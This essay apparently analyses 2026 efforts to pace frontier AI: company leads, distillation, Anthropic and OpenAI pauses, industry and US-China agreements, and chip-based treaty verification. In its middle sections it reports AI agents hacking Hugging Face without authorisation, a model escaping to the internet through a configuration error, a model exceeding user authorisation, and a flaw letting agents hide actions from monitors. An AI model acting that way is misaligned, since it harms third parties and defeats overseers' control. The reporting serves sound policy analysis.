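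The size of a lead also depends on the task. In Anthropic's own tests from April, reproduced in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026), Mythos scored 20 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a hard software engineering test. It beat Google's model by 0.2 points on a set of difficult science questions, where every score was above 90 per cent. The writer Ramez Naam, using a broader index, concluded that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that this comparison means much, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #3*.

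Even the longest of these leads, twelve months, is a third of the time that A wanted for its public debate.

### How copying ties a follower to the leader

The argument against delay assumes that the rival keeps its speed when the careful actor slows down. ChinaTalk disputes this for Chinese companies, arguing that part of their speed comes from following American companies. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to escape the wind.

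The best-known way to benefit from a leader's work is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company a few months behind can also adopt methods the leader has already shown to work, and buy the same training data and practice tasks once their price has fallen. It can read published research, and it can steal unpublished research or hear about it from people who move between companies.

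The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American lead by about 6.5 months. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observed. ChinaTalk concludes that without any copying China would be 13–14 months behind.

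The effect of a slowdown then depends on what the American companies slow. If they keep building but hold each model for another six months before release, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap between the best models in each country might stay the same or even widen. If the American companies instead use less computing power, their lead shrinks, but by a smaller proportion than their computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of their advantage in computing power adds the same number of months to their lead. Their sixteen-fold advantage is four doublings, so each adds 3.25 months to their 13-month lead. Giving up half of their computing power would cut that lead to 9.75 months. If Chinese companies still closed half of the gap by copying, the remaining lead would fall from 6.5 months to just under five.

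The evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP relied partly on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on its own model, R1. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, whereas a company that copies a rival's product sees only what the rival shows its customers. The estimates are also not quite consistent. If the true gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, adding 6.5 months for distillation gives 15.5, well above the 13 that computing power is supposed to explain. Either distillation narrows the gap by less than IFP thinks, or the Americans have some other advantage.

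The American companies have also made copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who collect answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data taken by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects copiers to find ways round them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skill less well than mathematical skill, because a customer can see the code a model writes and most of the steps it took, and can run the code to check it. Chinese companies seem to have copied most in programming, where they also seem closest to the Americans. Programming is also the most useful skill for building the next AI system, so the average gap may overstate the lead that matters.

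Successful defences against copying would lengthen the leader's lead and give it more time to slow down. But they would also make the follower less dependent on the leader, so a slowdown by the leader would no longer slow the follower. While copying continues, a short pause may have little effect at first, because the follower can keep learning from models already on sale.

ChinaTalk concludes that if all the leading American companies slowed down together, the United States would probably stay ahead of China even without an agreement. This is little reassurance for a company that slows down alone, which has to worry first about competitors in its own country. Anthropic's include Google and OpenAI, which have their own research programmes and enormous computing power.

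### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

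Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends the company's position by supposing that things would go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic built powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent of the time if somebody else did. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet.

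RogerDearnaley's numerical version of the argument against delay leaves out the possibilities that Anthropic might stay in the race and lose, and that its presence might make everyone hurry. If Anthropic had a one in three chance of coming first, staying in would give a 67 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 60 per cent if it stopped. But if the extra competition lowered every company's chance of success by more than about 7 percentage points, stopping would be better. The numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the effect of the extra competition.

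Amodei's strategy, the "race to the top", is to show that careful development is possible and so pressure other companies to match it. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best company's precautions are far from good enough. He also points to Amodei's concession that the strategy still works to some extent for a company in second place.

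In October Anthropic gave investors a similar message about competition in the prospectus for its share sale. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes this to mean that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also describes using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and warns that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Yet in the same prospectus it disclosed that it had just delayed a training run unilaterally.

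### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic and OpenAI held back several models and training runs in 2026:

| What the company delayed | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | Use by partners in cyber defence |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
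| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests by AI agents |
| OpenAI: an update to its Astra model | Late September to 17 November | Work on a replacement |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Product releases and safety research |

The longest delay was in releasing a finished model, Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the general public until it had stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amodei wrote in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay protected the public from misuse but did not slow the growth of capability, because Anthropic had already developed the model.

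Anthropic may also have given up less by delaying than Amodei suggests. R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision. In April Anthropic stopped Claude subscribers from using their subscriptions with some outside agent software, and its website had been unavailable for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos to everyone in February, it would have had to wait for part of the four months anyway. Amodei has not said how many customers the company could have served, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to the shortage.

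Delays matter commercially because AI models age quickly. Yeni Şafak reports from the prospectus that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A company that delays a model by four months can still sell it, but by then customers may have a comparable one from a competitor. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however business goes. A delay of several weeks is a small problem for such a company, but a pause of several years could ruin it because it would face the same bills with only old products to sell.

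### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some training after its systems had already caused harm. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models intended for release.

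OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products also went on, and OpenAI itself wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

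OpenAI's monitoring of its models will keep using computing power after the pause ends. Automated systems now watch the models for dangerous behaviour, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models. A company with a fixed supply of chips for both could therefore run about 17 per cent less research. Experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation of the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for OpenAI. The company described the cost of its security work as great but gave no total.

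The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI cut its models off from the internet and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

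Outsiders could check part of this. In a pilot project, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Their findings make it more credible that the pause addressed real problems, but do not show that 11 days were enough.

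In late September OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because it did not stay well enough within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers might have disliked a model that exceeded its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety one.

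### A training run that nobody outside can see

Anthropic's delay in the winter was different because no accident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary.

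Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6–12 month lead, and nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. But weeks are an imperfect measure of progress lost. A critical commentary by Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, cites a METR study of Anthropic in which capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. If rivals have sped up as much, they can now gain as much ground in six weeks as they previously did in twelve. However, a company that delays pretraining can use the same chips and staff to improve its existing models. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

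Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough. There is some evidence beyond Amodei's word, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in its prospectus of 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so an invented delay is unlikely, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus does not show how much progress the company gave up.

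Anthropic also kept releasing products. Amodei first called for the industry to slow down in September, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, followed by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases are consistent with the announcement because Anthropic had pretrained the underlying models earlier, but they mean that customers and investors have hardly felt the delay so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Any cost will appear when the next generation of models comes out late.

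Amodei announced another restriction, on how Anthropic uses AI to build AI. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Researchers can presumably still use the previous model during those two weeks, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. If the new model made their work 10 per cent faster, the wait would set them back just over a day. They would lose much more if the new model could do research that the old one could not.

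Like the delay, the 14-day rule is hard to verify. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and that Amodei did not say anyone would check the computer logs. Better training methods can make a model both safer and more capable, so Anthropic's staff could disagree in good faith about which experiments the rule allows.

### What rivals did meanwhile

No large rival stopped releasing models while Anthropic or OpenAI held back. Meta introduced Muse Spark in April, a day after Anthropic announced it would not put Mythos on general sale. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after the prospectus revealed Anthropic's delay.

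Google was the busiest. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, the first at the beginning of October, just as OpenAI resumed training. Google's announcement of the fourth, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, claims that it ranks third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two larger and slower models. Artificial Analysis considered Neon only a small advance on Google's earlier Carbon, so the four releases were not all large steps in capability.

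Google's releases show that the pauses did not make it stop, but nobody outside the company knows whether it sped up to take advantage of them. A new family of models takes months to prepare, so Google must have begun Gemini 4 well before the September pause. It also could not have learned of Anthropic's winter delay from the prospectus until late October, after the first Gemini 4 release. Google might have kept the same schedule if everyone else had been training at full speed. A change in its plans for the next large training run would be better evidence, but companies do not publish those plans.

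The pauses were also too short to show how rivals would respond if a leader stopped for a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits until its rival catches up, and neither company came close to doing that. A rival that learns of an 11-day pause has little reason to change its budget or hire more people, however it would respond to a long one.

There is slightly more evidence that an AI company can influence its rivals' precautions than their speed. Google planned to offer the version of Neon built for cybersecurity only to trusted defenders, much as Anthropic had first done with Mythos. Google may have followed Anthropic's example or seen the same danger itself. Amodei's evidence that companies copy each other's precautions comes from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the employers they turned down, and says those employers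 then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to be hired, which would give other companies a false idea of how much those practices matter.

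## Attempts at joint restraint in AI in 2026

A company that pauses alone cannot tell whether its rivals are being as careful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, complained about this on 30 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They said their own pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost". By then employees, executives and governments had spent months trying to turn separate caution into agreement:

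| Attempt | Request or promise | Made to | Consequence for a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Help to develop ways of slowing AI | US government | None, since signatories promised nothing |
| Amodei's essay and endorsements, 12 September | Support for slower progress; two companies promise to admit outside evaluators | The public | Embarrassment |
| US–China dialogue, 25 September | Talks and a channel for incidents | Each other | None announced |
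| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside auditors | The president | No legal penalty |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | Each other | None announced |
| Amodei's proposal, 30 November | A law that limits training and use | Congress | Regulators could block a model |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Shared limits on capability | Other AI companies | Not specified |

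### The employees' letter

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatories. They warn that once AI systems can do AI research, capability may grow faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

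The signatories include people who help set their companies' plans, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their personal comments show that they want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI calls the race "deadly" and wants companies to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, writes only of a "possible need" for coordination and would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considers US support essential to the liberties of the free world. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they want to slow down now.

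Schulman signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees the problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this could lead both firms to pace, unless they expected to earn more if both raced.

AI companies had suggested joint limits before. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility that developers would agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, with an international authority to inspect them. Anthropic has also floated a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range missiles. It said the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's proposal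 was a genuine call to slow down, because Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

### One Saturday in September

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarised his plan in three steps. Companies would give evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

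Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and went further than the other two by promising that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

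None of them said how much slower progress should be. In a longer statement a few days later, Altman explained that pacing meant accepting slower progress than was possible, because safety work takes time and money, but did not mean stopping (Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). By that definition, a company that spends one extra week on tests is pacing. Its rivals could not accuse it of defecting, however fast it went, so they would have no agreed point at which to respond.

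Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. By his estimate of that lead, the companies could delay by a total of 6–12 months, after which they would have to return to full speed unless China had slowed down too.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that any slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape rules for its own benefit. Anthropic's winter delay partly meets this challenge.

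### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages, three times the loss they can prove.

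The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written in an essay that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. The waiver would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

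The statements can be read innocently. Altman was speaking about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which a company can largely do alone, and four executives who each favour slower progress have not necessarily agreed on anything. The vagueness of their endorsements makes them weak as restraint but may help the executives in court. An agreement with dates, inspections and penalties would restrain them better but give plaintiffs a much clearer target.

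Antitrust law can thus reverse the incentives in the repeated game, because a company risks paying damages if it keeps an agreement to slow down but not if it breaks the agreement and races. Consumers need some protection of this kind, since rivals can also coordinate to exploit them, as the US government accused airlines of doing through their shared fare system. A law requiring restraint would avoid the conflict, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei giving another reason to prefer regulation, which is that it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

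### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Amodei outlined such a law. This was weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, explains that government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and that regulators could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies could not pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

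The most novel part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, train and test their own successors without people. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

A simple calculation shows what such a wait would do. Suppose a new model makes research v times as fast as the old model did, and the company has to wait w days before using it. If the next model needs more work than the old one can do during the wait, the delay is

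w(1 − 1/v)

With a 90-day wait, a company loses about eight days if its new model would make research 10 per cent faster, 45 days if it would double the speed, and 81 days if it would make research ten times as fast. The rule therefore has little effect while AI gives modest help, and its greatest effect if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. If each model could be built only with help from the one before, a company could produce about six generations a year under a 60-day wait and four under a 90-day wait.

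Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The calculation supports him, since six large steps in a year could still be far more than governments could adapt to. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant", unless the law counted them together.

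A longer wait would reduce the American lead, because it would bind American companies and not Chinese ones. Four delays of 45 days add up to about six months, which is the low end of Amodei's estimate of that lead. The lead would shrink less if Chinese companies also slowed down because they had less to copy.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* within hours of Amodei's proposal. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because even an AI system with good values could slip out of control if nobody understood it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The main test at the first limit would be whether people could still monitor what the models were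 doing. OpenAI says that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time.

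Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists several weaknesses in OpenAI's proposal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

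The two proposals differ most in who decides. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI describes standards that developers would agree on and gives governments no particular role. If companies agreed among themselves on a maximum capability, that would be much closer to the kind of agreement the plaintiffs allege than what the companies did in September.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue against Amodei's plan that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". The same objection applies to OpenAI's plan. If they are right, a threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to apply it, which is a reason to stop at a fixed level rather than judge each model separately. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something similar. Their bill, introduced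 in September, would permanently ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules, but Amodei still opposes any pause.

### Who would gain from slower progress

Critics on the left and right suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why an industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. The American Conservative argues that established companies could afford new rules that would crush smaller companies. It also doubts that the evaluators are independent, and reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's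 president. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

The payment is the more serious problem. An evaluator that depends on a company for $200 million a year has a reason not to offend it, much as Japan had little reason to expose the whaling fleets that sold it meat. Government funding would weaken this incentive, as would a levy on all developers, distributed by a regulator.

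The charge that the rules would crush small companies is weaker against what Amodei proposed. His law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, and a limit on capability would stop the leader first while followers caught up. Newcomers would face the costs only once they came near the frontier. Those costs could still keep some of them out, which could benefit Anthropic even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

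Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that AI companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obey that law. Mowshowitz, who doubts much of Anthropic's strategy, agrees with both positions. Amodei has also promised to make passing the law one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that the company will oppose strong legislation anyway, and suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

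Congress may soon provide a test of joint restraint. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). President Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

### The White House accord

Trump has refused to slow AI down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". But he accepted some voluntary safeguards on 29 September, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

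In an accord on AI development, tech companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody could enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *"Robust Internal Control"* (2026).

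None of these three measures limits the speed of development. An auditor might still make later limits easier to agree on if its reports showed the companies how careful their rivals were. The accord also brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose heads were not among the three who endorsed Amodei's essay the day it was published. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Amodei's November proposals go further, with mandatory testing and rules for models that companies use only internally.

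### Washington and Beijing

When the American executives called for slower progress in September, Berkowitz observed that nobody in China had changed their mind in the same way. The Chinese state outlet Global Times, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. The accusation has some basis in his plan. He wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips, and he relies on the American lead to provide time to be careful. Chinese officials could see this as similar to the naval treaty that limited Japan to three fifths of the American tonnage.

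Amodei's defenders can reply that without the restrictions American companies would have less room to slow down, which would make the race more dangerous for China too. Beijing will accept that argument only if it fears losing control of AI more than it fears staying behind. The United States could make a stronger offer by promising to relax some restrictions in return for limits it could verify, but this would shorten the lead that Amodei wants to use.

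The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet issued on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The fact sheet announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, so either government could stay silent about an accident without breaking a promise.

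On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, it is unclear whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supports the understanding but warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless states define which decisions humans must make. He adds that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war.

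Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. At the summit of Pacific-rim leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, though he also said "we have to watch it". A sceptic could conclude that the talks let both leaders look responsible while their countries race to develop AI.

The incident channel could still be useful during a race. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation, but Beijing would have to believe it, which is difficult when the US also conducts secret cyber operations.

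Talks can also begin before limits are possible, as the American and Soviet missile talks did before either side could count the other's silos by satellite. The United States and China would need a comparable way to count chips or training runs before either could safely promise restraint.

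## Verifying and enforcing restraint in AI

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with chips, because they are the easiest part of AI to count. Chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Ideas and finished models leave much less to inspect.

One of the strictest proposals is a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe AI applications. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. *How to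 Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with those of other proposals, two of which ban only runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times as large.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, governments would benefit from knowing where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the AI systems trained on them can do.

### Finding the chips

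New chips would be fairly easy to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today.

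Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

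Satellite images reveal data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. The table describes sites of three sizes. The last two columns show how long each would take to reach the two limits if every chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for so small a building | 3 days | 8 years |
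| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 790 years |

In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest site in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape notice if its owner tried to hide it.

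A 1,000-chip site could therefore break MIRI's limit in a month without looking unusual from above. But a training run of 10^24 operations is far smaller than the runs that produced today's leading models, so the cheater would still be far from overtaking anyone. A low limit is harder to police than a high one, but it gives the other parties more time to discover a breach before it becomes dangerous.

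### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an old one. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in a regular pattern. A cheater can disguise this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the best disguise found was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but needed 93 per cent more computing to achieve the same result. A six-month run would therefore take nearly a year on the same chips, giving inspectors more time to detect it.

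For a declared training run, the developer could give inspectors cryptographic commitments, short codes that reveal nothing about the data but let the developer prove later that the data has not been changed. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on chips they trust to see whether they get about the same result. They would also use power meters and network taps, which record a sample of the traffic between chips, to check whether the chips had done any undeclared work.

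Developers will not hand over their models and code if a rival might steal them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. The centre would check each side's secret material and release only the results. If this worked, it would remove much of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) also argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets. But nobody has yet shown that such a centre could withstand the best state hackers.

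### How long it would take to build

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. External devices such as network taps might need only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New security features inside chips would take several years to spread, because manufacturers would have to design them and owners would have to replace old chips.

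*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, estimates that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would cost about $600 billion. Relying on existing security features would avoid much of this expense, but they have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules.

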